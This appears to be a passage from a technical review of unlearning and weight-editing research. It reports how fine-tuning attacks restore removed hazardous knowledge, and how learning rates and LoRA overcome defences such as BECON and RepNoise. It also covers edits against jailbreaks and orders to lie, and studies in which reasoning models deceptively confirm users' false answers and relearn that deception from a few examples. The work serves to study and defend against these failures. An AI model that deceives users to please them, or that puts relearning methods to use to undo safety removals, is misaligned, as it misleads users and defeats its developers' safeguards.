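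Wen and Zhang take this as a sign that ROME erases the old knowledge well. The result suggests that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse the edit, because that would move the layer's output back towards the old value and "Microsoft" would return. But an answer can drop out of the top three and still be recoverable. Holmov and colleagues' mask recovered most of the old answers after ROME edits to the same model.

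Freezing layers helped preserve edits. When Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, edited facts survived just as well as pretrained ones. This seems to conflict with Cheng's finding that edits faded even when the edited layers were frozen. The results may differ because training only later layers can't change the key that reaches the edited layer, while training all the unedited layers can.

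None of these experiments used refusals as the new answer. If fine-tuning weakened a refusal, the model might guess, as models did here when their replacement answers weakened, or it might give the deleted fact.

### Facts that return without being retaught

Deeb and Roger measured directly how much old knowledge returned, using their held-out relearning test. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on randomly chosen wrong answers, the closest of the three to a replacement edit. They considered only settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent.

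The researchers used historical dates, WMDP questions, invented birth years and academic subjects from MMLU. They grouped the MMLU subjects into ten broad categories with little overlap, and used four for retraining, one for testing and five as the retain set. The birth years were the only facts the model had not learned in pretraining, so the researchers first had to train it on them.

For the pretrained facts, all three methods had recovery rates of at least 88 per cent. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts restored nearly all the accuracy on the others. Gradient difference and RMU had clearly lowered accuracy before the retraining, so they would have appeared successful in ordinary tests.

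Even when the researchers strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent, retraining still restored much of the knowledge of historical dates. The need to protect other abilities therefore doesn't explain why the methods failed to remove the facts.

The invented birth years gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rate was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Since guessing would give an accuracy of 25 per cent, little of the information came back. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that is easier to reverse. They tested only one set of invented facts, but the result suggests that a method could pass a relearning test on the invented authors or contracts in benchmarks such as TOFU and PISTOL and still fail on facts from pretraining.

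They also checked whether the test could detect a model that hides facts about some people but not others. They trained the first half of the layers on the birth years, then froze those layers, which guaranteed that the facts stayed in the weights, and ran unlearning on the second half. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35 per cent for the chosen people and left it at 82 per cent for others. Retraining on some of the chosen people quickly raised accuracy on the rest of that group to 83 per cent.

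Deeb and Roger didn't test ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. The closest evidence for those editors comes from the LACUNA and PISCES experiments, where much of the unwanted content returned after AlphaEdit.

### Pruned concepts in other neurons

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) deleted neurons from three small models that they had trained to label names in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names and other words, then deleted the top half by setting their weights to zero.

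After pruning, DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. Place names had mostly activated neurons in later layers before the pruning, but after retraining the concept reappeared in earlier layers. The neurons that took it over had often responded to similar words before, and now responded to a mixture of old and new concepts.

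The retraining data contained labelled place names, so the model may have learned the concept again rather than recovered it. The ranking also didn't reliably identify the neurons that mattered. In DistilGPT2, removing the same number of random neurons lowered performance more than removing the supposed concept neurons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about hidden memories. It does show that a model can store the same thing elsewhere, so keeping the original neurons switched off isn't enough to make a deletion last.

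### Avoiding the directions that retraining restores

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several ways to make unlearning last. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) first examined why retraining is so effective at undoing unlearning. They recorded feed-forward activations in Llama 3.1 8B as it processed text from the forget set. Using principal component analysis, they found that a few directions accounted for most of the variation in these activations.

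Unlearning mainly changed the vectors along the dominant directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90 per cent of that change. It reversed much less of the change along minor directions. A simplified mathematical model gives the share reversed after T training steps as

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, retraining reverses 95 per cent of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses 3 per cent. The paper's explanation is that dominant directions carry what many texts have in common, so training on some forgotten facts also restores them for the others.

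Two methods use this idea. Sondej and Yang's Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), from 2025, removes the dominant directions from the gradient before each unlearning step. Xiao and colleagues propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes them from the model's internal vectors before computing the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − the sum of (h·vₖ)vₖ over the removed directions

The removed directions are the average vector's direction and those with the most variation around it. The two methods can be combined and added to different unlearning losses. One of these losses, MLP Breaking, acts directly on feed-forward layers. If h is a layer's current output and h₀ its original output for the same token, the loss is

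max(0, h·h₀ / ‖h₀‖²)

One loss, like the first term in ZeroUnlearn, falls to zero when the new output is at right angles to the old one. The other comes from RMU and acts on the residual stream.

The table shows accuracy on held-out questions after retraining; guessing would give about 25 per cent. The last column is the MMLU score after the cybersecurity unlearning but before retraining.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years | MMLU |
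|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no retraining | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 | 65.1 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 | 52.8 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 | 64.1 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 | 64.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 | 60.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 | 64.7 |

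These results are striking for pretrained facts, especially since the best combination hardly lowered the MMLU score. CIR produced most of the improvement. MCU alone helped only a little, but adding it to CIR lowered recovery further. Removing 32 random directions instead of the dominant ones gave 37.6 per cent on cybersecurity, about the same as CIR alone, so the choice of directions seems to matter.

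The results don't prove that the facts are gone. The minor directions are largely specific to individual facts, so changing them could hide each fact separately, and Deeb and Roger expected their test to miss this case.

### Flatter and immunised loss regions

Other defences aim to slow the retraining itself. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights at which the unlearning loss stays low even after the worst small change to them, so a few steps of retraining should have less effect. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, SAM reduced recovery slightly but inconsistently, often with some loss of other abilities.

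Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, go further with BECON, which reshapes the loss that an attacker would try to lower. If L is the model's loss on unwanted material and g is its gradient, a step of length ρ in the attacker's best direction lowers the loss by about

L(θ) − L(θ − ρg/‖g‖) ≈ ρ‖g‖

BECON penalises this drop, which places the model on a plateau where each fine-tuning step achieves little. It is also designed to make the loss very steep in some directions and very flat in others. The steep directions force an attacker to take small steps, which make little progress along the flat ones. These penalties aren't specific to the feed-forward layers.

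In Zephyr-7B, unlearning with NPO reduced accuracy on hazardous biology to 26 per cent. Three epochs of retraining raised it to 51 per cent, but it stayed at 26 per cent when unlearning had also used BECON. With 60 training samples, accuracy rose to 63 per cent without BECON, about the original model's level, and to 36 per cent with it. The retraining samples came from the forget set, so this test measures how quickly the model relearns the subject rather than whether its knowledge survived unlearning, and a model that relearns slowly could still store every fact.

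### Unlearning in layers

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses everything in the forget set, so retraining on a few facts disables it and restores the rest. Their method tries to create several mechanisms by splitting the forget set into three groups and unlearning in stages.

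1. Unlearn A while training the model to retain B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while retaining C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage must produce a mechanism that suppresses A but not B or C. If an attacker later retrains the model on C, that mechanism should stay in place and keep A hidden.

The researchers combined this procedure with RMU, which changes feed-forward weights in its standard form, and tested it on WMDP questions in Zephyr-7B. They retrained the models on either multiple-choice questions or raw text about the same material. The table shows accuracy on a group of questions that wasn't used for retraining.

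| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| C | B | 39% | 34% | 44% | 42% |
| A | B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| B | C | 46% | 50% | 48% | 54% |

The protection works mostly in one direction. Retraining the model on the facts in group C left its accuracy on group A almost at chance, but an attacker who had facts from A could recover C more easily than after ordinary RMU. The layered version protected the groups more evenly when it used SimNPO instead of RMU.

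Training on raw text weakened the defence considerably, raising accuracy on A from 26 to 36 per cent for an attacker who retrained on C. Much of the protection against multiple-choice training was therefore suppression, as expected of a method designed to add separate mechanisms that suppress facts, not to erase them. The method also requires careful tuning at each stage and becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows.

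### Distilling the treated model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher no longer expresses a fact, a fresh student has no obvious way to learn it, even if the teacher's weights still contain it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses this idea in a method called UNDO. UNDO first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an existing method. It then copies the resulting model, adds random noise to the copy's weights, and trains the copy to match the model it came from.

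The noise affects the whole network, so the method doesn't depend on locating a fact or on feed-forward layers storing it. In Gemma-2-2B, adding UNDO to two suppression methods, including RMU, made hazardous knowledge from WMDP harder to relearn, but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average. Distillation takes far more compute than ordinary unlearning, but a developer who already plans to distil a model into a smaller one can unlearn first with little extra compute.

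Of these countermeasures, distillation has the clearest mechanism for removing knowledge, because it damages the old weights with noise and then trains this damaged copy, the student, to match the outputs of the suppressed model, the teacher. How much it removes depends on how thorough the suppression was. If the teacher is asked where the Space Needle is and ranks a refusal first but "Seattle" second, a student that copies its probabilities will learn that ranking too. Knowledge can also survive in the student if the noise is too weak.

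### Why one attack isn't enough

A model can resist one kind of retraining but recover removed knowledge under another, partly because different training data activates different parts of the network. Multiple-choice questions may teach a model to answer a certain kind of question again, while raw text may act more directly on its internal representation of the subject. The mixture of data also matters. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) used RMU to remove knowledge of authors in the TOFU dataset from a 3-billion-weight Llama model. They then measured extraction strength, the share of an old answer that the model could complete, which was 0.05 after unlearning. Fine-tuning on retained authors raised it to 0.12, on forgotten authors to 0.14, and on both to 0.76.

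The attacker also chooses how to train. A plateau slows training that takes small steps, but a higher learning rate or a longer run can carry the model past it. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a BECON model on harmful replies, 1 per cent of its answers were harmful at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 34 per cent at 0.00005. They conclude that the method slows such training but does not prevent it.

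Deeb and Roger found much the same with RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. When they searched widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also note that another defence, TAR, is vulnerable to methods such as LoRA, which train only a small number of weights. Testing a single fine-tuning setup can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is, because a real attacker will use whichever setup works best.

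### Distance from the original weights

Running many attacks takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict robustness from the weights alone. One obvious measure is the distance between the original and treated weights, ‖θ_new − θ_old‖. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier work linked greater distance to better resistance, on the reasoning that retraining would have to move the weights further to undo the treatment.

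But distance doesn't show which weights moved. Adding random noise to every weight produces a large distance, but the model loses most of its other abilities along with the unwanted facts. Ranking working models by distance also gave the wrong order. In the 3-billion-weight Llama, a pruning method moved the weights by 191.9 and NPO by only 1.5, yet after fine-tuning on both forgotten and retained authors, extraction strength was higher for the pruned model (0.44) than for the NPO model (0.28).

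Chen and colleagues argue that the change should fall on weights that matter for the forgotten material and not for the rest. For a weight Wᵢⱼ, which carries input j to output i, they define

Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| × (activity of input j on forgotten text / its activity on retained text)

Rᵢⱼ is the same with the ratio inverted. If D contains the squared change to every weight, their predictor is

FRAG = cosine(F, D) − cosine(R, D)

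A weight's gradient is proportional to the activity of its input. In a feed-forward output matrix, that input is one neuron's coefficient, a single entry in the key. If the neuron is active only on forgotten text, fine-tuning on other text can't change the weight, so an edit to it should survive. The protection weakens when an attacker has some of the forgotten text, because fine-tuning on that text activates the neuron again.

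Across 30 treated models that still worked, higher FRAG scores predicted less recovery under the mixed attack, measured by the increase in extraction strength. The rank correlation was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. When the researchers excluded models made with their own pruning method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10. However, FRAG mostly separates pruning from ordinary training and is much worse at ranking ordinary training methods against one another. These correlations also come from TOFU, whose facts the models learned by fine-tuning.

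Their pruning method, FRP, zeroes weights with high F and low R in the attention and feed-forward layers. With a mild penalty for pruning weights that matter to retained text, it kept extraction strength at 0.20 under the mixed attack in the same Llama model. On WMDP cybersecurity questions in Qwen2.5-14B, a version without that penalty lowered accuracy from 58 to 43 per cent, still well above guessing, and fine-tuning on retained data didn't raise it again. This version also cut the MMLU score from 79 to 67 per cent.

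## Removing behaviours instead of facts

An editor can delete a model's memory of where the Space Needle is by using the key at the tower's name. Insults have no such key because they can follow almost any prompt, so researchers have often changed what feed-forward layers output, whatever the input. Others have looked for words or instructions that tend to trigger the behaviour and used those as keys.

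An older approach is preference training, such as DPO, which teaches a model to favour polite replies over rude ones. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2024) found that this training bypassed the vectors that promote toxic text without removing them. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) cite that work as evidence that such training is easy to undo, and try to remove the toxic directions from the weights directly.

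### Taking a direction out of the weights

Their method, ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of sentences, one harmless and one toxic. Uppaal and colleagues used pairs that Andrew Lee and colleagues had made by taking harmless text from Wikipedia and generating toxic counterparts.
2. Run the model on both and record a vector for each sentence at each layer to be edited. Subtract the harmless vectors from the toxic ones, which gives a matrix T₀ with one row per pair.
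3. Remove the part of each row that lies along μ, the average harmless vector: T = T₀(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
4. Apply singular value decomposition to T to find the directions in which the pairs differ most. The top few directions become the columns of a matrix V.
5. Replace the feed-forward output matrix W of each chosen layer with

W′ = (I − VVᵀ)W

The matrix VVᵀ picks out the part of a vector that lies along the chosen toxic directions. ProFS subtracts this part from every output of the layer, so any key k now gives Wk − VVᵀWk. With ROME, how much an output changes depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited key.

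In GPT-2, the words closest to the first two directions were mostly swear words and insults. The next two directions seemed to represent general topics, with words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues removed only two directions from GPT-2, starting at layer 11, and ten from larger models.

A layer with two output coordinates shows what happens when a useful direction overlaps with a toxic one. Suppose the toxic direction is v = (1, 0), so the projection sets the first coordinate to zero. A useful vector at right angles to it, (0, 1), doesn't change. But suppose the model represents anatomical words, which appear in both insults and medical advice, by the direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection turns u into (0, 0.8). Measured along u, this has a length of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the layer promotes those words at 64 per cent of their former strength. In general, a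 useful direction loses a fraction c² of its strength, where c is the cosine of its angle with v. The loss is 9 per cent when c is 0.3 and 81 per cent when c is 0.9.

Skipping step 3 causes this kind of damage in a real model. The average harmless vector mostly represents punctuation and words such as "the", and is also the strongest direction in T₀. When the researchers left it in T₀, the edit removed it from the layers' outputs. GPT-2's text became nonsense, and its perplexity rose to 94.9, compared with 32.5 for the full method. The toxicity score alone would not have revealed this damage, because it fell to 9.9 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent for the full method.

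The full method lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 48.0 to 26.8 per cent with 500 pairs, while DPO reached 36.4 per cent with 2,000. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Mislabelling half the pairs hardly changed the edit, because swapping the two sentences in a pair only reverses the sign of a row in T, which leaves the directions the same. The drawback is that the projection removes both ends of each direction, so a neuron whose value pushed against insults loses that effect too.

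In *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) group ProFS with other methods that alter a model's activations or weights without training it. They find that these methods improve truthfulness and reduce bias more than the alternatives do, but often make models less useful.

A projection is closer to removal than ROME's update in one respect. Anyone who works out the matrix that ROME added can subtract it, but the part that a projection removes, VVᵀW, can't be calculated from what remains in the edited layers. In GPT-2, however, that part has a rank of only two in each edited layer, and LoRA is designed to learn such low-rank changes. Attention and the unedited lower layers can also still write along the removed directions, which may explain why more than half of the toxicity remained. Uppaal and colleagues' main experiments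 don't test whether fine-tuning restores the toxicity that the edit removed.

### Trigger words as keys

A behaviour may have usable keys if particular words tend to trigger it. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, tested this with 1,298 prompts that seemed fairly innocuous but usually led GPT-2 XL to write toxic text. They took the most toxic phrase in each prompt as the key and the first word of the toxic continuation as the value.

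Causal tracing pointed to the first six feed-forward layers for most prompts. The researchers used MEMIT to replace the toxic continuation with a stock refusal. Editing several randomly chosen layers reduced toxic continuations from 62.9 to 28.6 per cent, while editing the traced layers reduced them only to 53.4 per cent. Perplexity on the prompts rose from 78 to about 106 in both cases. As with facts, the strongest trace didn't show where an edit would work best. However, the text often degenerated after edits to random layers, which may explain part of the larger reduction.

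On about 100 of the prompts, Das and colleagues also tried lowering the probability of the toxic word without supplying a replacement.

| Change | Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a refusal | Random early layers | 27.3% | 133.0 |
| Write a refusal | Traced layers | 31.3% | 105.6 |
| Lower the toxic word's probability | Random early layers | 19.4% | 125.9 |
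| Lower the toxic word's probability | Traced layers | 22.3% | 102.4 |

Lowering the probability worked better on both measures, probably because a refusal is rarely a natural way to continue an unfinished prompt. But the researchers tested only the prompts they had edited, so the results show only that MEMIT can change the model's response to a list of phrases, which is much like editing a list of facts. Showing that the model had become less toxic in general would require testing it on new prompts.

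*EVA* does test new prompts. Its method assumes that a harmful request has to refer to the harm somehow, however the user disguises it. A second language model picks out the harmful word in a request, such as "hack", and writes varied sentences containing it. The key is the average of the feed-forward coefficients at that word. The new value is optimised to make the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that", with a penalty for changing its predictions on harmless requests. MEMIT's formula then writes the key and value into several layers.

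The researchers tested the edit with three automated jailbreak methods on four sets of harmful requests. They then repeated the tests with attacks built against the edited model. The table shows the attacks' average success rates.

| Model | Before editing | After editing | Attacks rebuilt for the edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 82.1% | 6.8% | 11.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
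| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.4% | 1.2% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The rebuilt attacks regained some of their effectiveness in three models but remained far less successful than before the edit. They used the same settings as the original attacks, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

Editing for one category of harm, such as cybercrime, also made attacks in other categories less successful. When the researchers plotted the keys for harmful words in two dimensions, those from different categories largely overlapped, which suggests that the layer represents something they have in common. This is the best evidence in these studies that a disposition can have something like a key. The same overlap could make the model refuse a historian's question about a bomb. Scores for general conversation fell in four of the five models (from 7.93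 to 7.35 out of 10 in Mistral), but general benchmarks contain few questions like the historian's, so their scores would hardly reflect such refusals.

EVA is designed to restore refusals, not to remove harmful knowledge. It assumes that a jailbreak makes the model treat a harmful request as harmless. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, make a stronger claim for a similar method. They trace a harmful word in the model's reply to the feed-forward layer that contributes most to it, edit that layer's output matrix, and call the resulting forgetting "irreversible". But their update has nearly the same form as MEMIT's, and nothing in the formula prevents later training from changing the matrix again.

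### Orders to lie

Some unwanted behaviours begin with an instruction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to make models disobey orders to give false answers. For the simplest version of their method, they wrote 25 general-knowledge questions, each with one instruction to answer falsely and another to answer truthfully. They ran the model on both and gave every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers a score proportional to

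|Wᵢⱼ| × (Aⱼ(false) − 2.7 × Aⱼ(true))

Aⱼ is the average activity of input j under each type of instruction. The score is positive only if the input is more than 2.7 times as active when the model has been told to answer falsely. Each input to a feed-forward output matrix is one entry of the key, so the score is meant to identify the parts of keys that are specific to instructions to answer falsely. The method then weakens, zeroes or slightly reverses the 4 per cent of weights with the highest scores in each matrix. Fewer than 1 per cent of the weights were on inputs that passed the threshold, so most of the edited weights did not have positive scores. Editing only the weights with positive scores worked equally well on the main test.

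When ordered to deceive on new questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered honestly 31.0 per cent of the time before the edit and 87.7 per cent after it. Adding an instruction always to be truthful raised the figure to only 66.7 per cent. In Qwen2.5 3B, the edit raised the share of honest answers from 81.7 to 94.4 per cent. The researchers used the same procedure against orders to give sexist answers, with 25 questions about gender. Averaged over five models, sexist answers fell from 57.9 to 24.3 per cent, and to 11.9 per cent when the prompt also asked for fairness.

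The edit against lying also worked when the order to lie was hidden in a retrieved document, where it beat the comparison method by 7.2 percentage points on average. It transferred less well to conversations with several turns, doing 14.3 points worse than the comparison method when the conversation already contained a false answer. In a separate test of seven prompt formats, two of the four models were less honest over several turns than before the edit.

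After the edits against lying, four models complied between 8 and 29 percentage points less often with 150 legitimate requests for fiction, role-play and imagined situations, usually because they corrected the false statement they had been asked to write. Imprecise targeting doesn't fully explain this, because edits built from requests for fictional false answers reduced lying by 22.2 points, compared with 13.5 for edits built from explicit orders to lie. The weights therefore seem to respond to requests for false statements, whether or not anyone would be deceived. The edit against sexism also made Llama more honest when told to lie, so some of the affected weights probably help it follow unwanted orders more generally.

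The edit did not reduce lies that a model tells without being ordered to, because honesty would put it at a disadvantage. The edit also reduced general ability. Accuracy on MMLU fell by 3.4 percentage points on average and by 8.4 in Llama, and accuracy on a test of following harmless formatting instructions fell by 6.2 points on average.

The weights that the method identified for lying varied with the prompts used to build the edit. Edits built from two separate sets of 25 prompts shared only about half of their important weights, yet edits from three random sets made Llama honest on 84 to 90 per cent of validation questions. Restricting the edit to roughly the first half of the layers gave nearly the full benefit in three models. The weights that mattered acted while the model was reading the order, not while it was writing the answer.

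Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that their edit may bypass the behaviour instead of removing it, as Andrew Lee and colleagues found for preference training, and they cite the weak results in longer conversations as a sign of this. They also assume that nobody can alter the edited weights, so they don't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lying.

### Unlearning when a model deceives

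Tang and Khanna (2026) ran that test in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, but they changed the models by training adapters rather than editing feed-forward memories. They used two 32-billion-weight reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, here called R1. When instructed in the system prompt to please the user, both models often confirmed the user's wrong answer to a question that they answered correctly in a neutral setting.

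Tang and Khanna argue that removing such behaviour needs a different objective from the one used for facts. A model that wrongly agrees that the Space Needle is in Portland must keep the knowledge that it is in Seattle, but lose the link between pressure from the user and the false answer. Each item in their forget set is therefore a question asked with and without that pressure, included only if the pressure changed a correct answer into a deceptive one.

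NPO, which only makes the old answer less likely, reduced R1's rate of deceptive answers to new questions from 50.4 to 25.0 per cent. In QwQ the rate fell from 66.6 to 2.5 per cent, but many replies dropped the false claim and were still flattering. Because NPO doesn't specify a replacement, the probability taken from the old answer can go to almost any other answer.

The researchers had more success training the models to give their own neutral answer, along with the reasoning behind it, when under pressure:

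Loss = −log P(neutral reasoning and answer | question with pressure)

This reduced deception to 2.5 per cent in R1 and 0.7 per cent in QwQ. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, but the models began to ignore their system prompts. Before training, R1 kept 28 of 30 secrets that it was told to keep in a system prompt, such as a surprise party, and QwQ kept 27. Afterwards, each kept two. QwQ's compliance with harmless instructions in the system prompt fell from 94.2 to 74.8 per cent. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness, and explain that the model learned to reason as if the prompt weren't there.

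The researchers' own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to let it affect the answer. It also trains on a retain set of legitimate instructions, including instructions to keep secrets. Deception fell to 2.5 per cent in R1 and 1.0 per cent in QwQ, while R1 kept 25 of the secrets and QwQ kept 28. A retain set for a behaviour therefore has to include acceptable uses of whatever triggers it. The edit against lying lacked such examples for fiction.

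### Ten examples, then twenty-five

Tang and Khanna then retrained the treated models on a few examples of deception and tested them on other questions, much as in the held-out relearning test. The table shows how often an automatic check found the user's false claim in the models' answers. The original rates were 71.1 per cent for QwQ and 63.1 per cent for R1. "Neutral answers" means the first successful method, and "hardened" means its training also simulated this kind of attack.

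| Model and treatment | Before retraining | After 10 examples | After 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, neutral answers | 1.1% | 65.2% | 85.7% |
| QwQ, neutral answers, adapter merged into the weights | – | 2.2%, 3.3% (two runs) | 88.3% |
| QwQ, neutral answers, hardened | 3.3% | 4.0% | 85.7% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | – |
| R1, neutral answers | 4.9% | 82.5% | 56.3% |
| R1, neutral answers, hardened | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.3% |
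| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | – |

After the merged version of QwQ was retrained on ten examples, the behaviour still seemed almost completely removed, but by twenty-five the model gave false answers more often than the original. The treatment only slightly increased the amount of retraining needed to bring the behaviour back. PACT preserved more of the models' other behaviour than the simpler method did, but it was about as easy to undo.

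The quick return of deception doesn't by itself show that the old behaviour had survived. Ten examples might be enough to teach deception from scratch, and practice on one question may carry over to the rest. As a partial check, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models, which then lied on only 44 per cent (QwQ) and 31 per cent (R1) of the questions on which they had not lied before. This suggests the treated models were recovering some of the old behaviour, though the questions on which a model had not lied may also be the hardest ones on which to make it lie.

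Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Probes could still detect the pressure after treatment, and the late layers had learned a shift that counteracted its effect. Tang and Khanna think a few training steps cancel this shift. If they are right, the original response to pressure is still in the weights, and the treatment suppressed it rather than removing it.

The higher threshold can still be useful to a company that keeps control of its model. After 100 training steps on the models' own honest answers to related questions, the simpler treatment was still effective, and false claims appeared in 2.2 per cent of QwQ's answers and 5.8 per cent of R1's. Even complete removal might not help for long in a published model, because a model that can identify both the truth and what a user wants to hear already has nearly all the abilities needed for deception.

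Hardening made the deception more difficult to restore, but R1 also reverted after fifty examples, and a higher learning rate restored much of the deception in both models after ten. Hardening also made the context blindness worse. Before treatment, QwQ's reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in nearly every case. The proportion fell to 34 per cent after training on neutral answers, and to 7 per cent with hardening.
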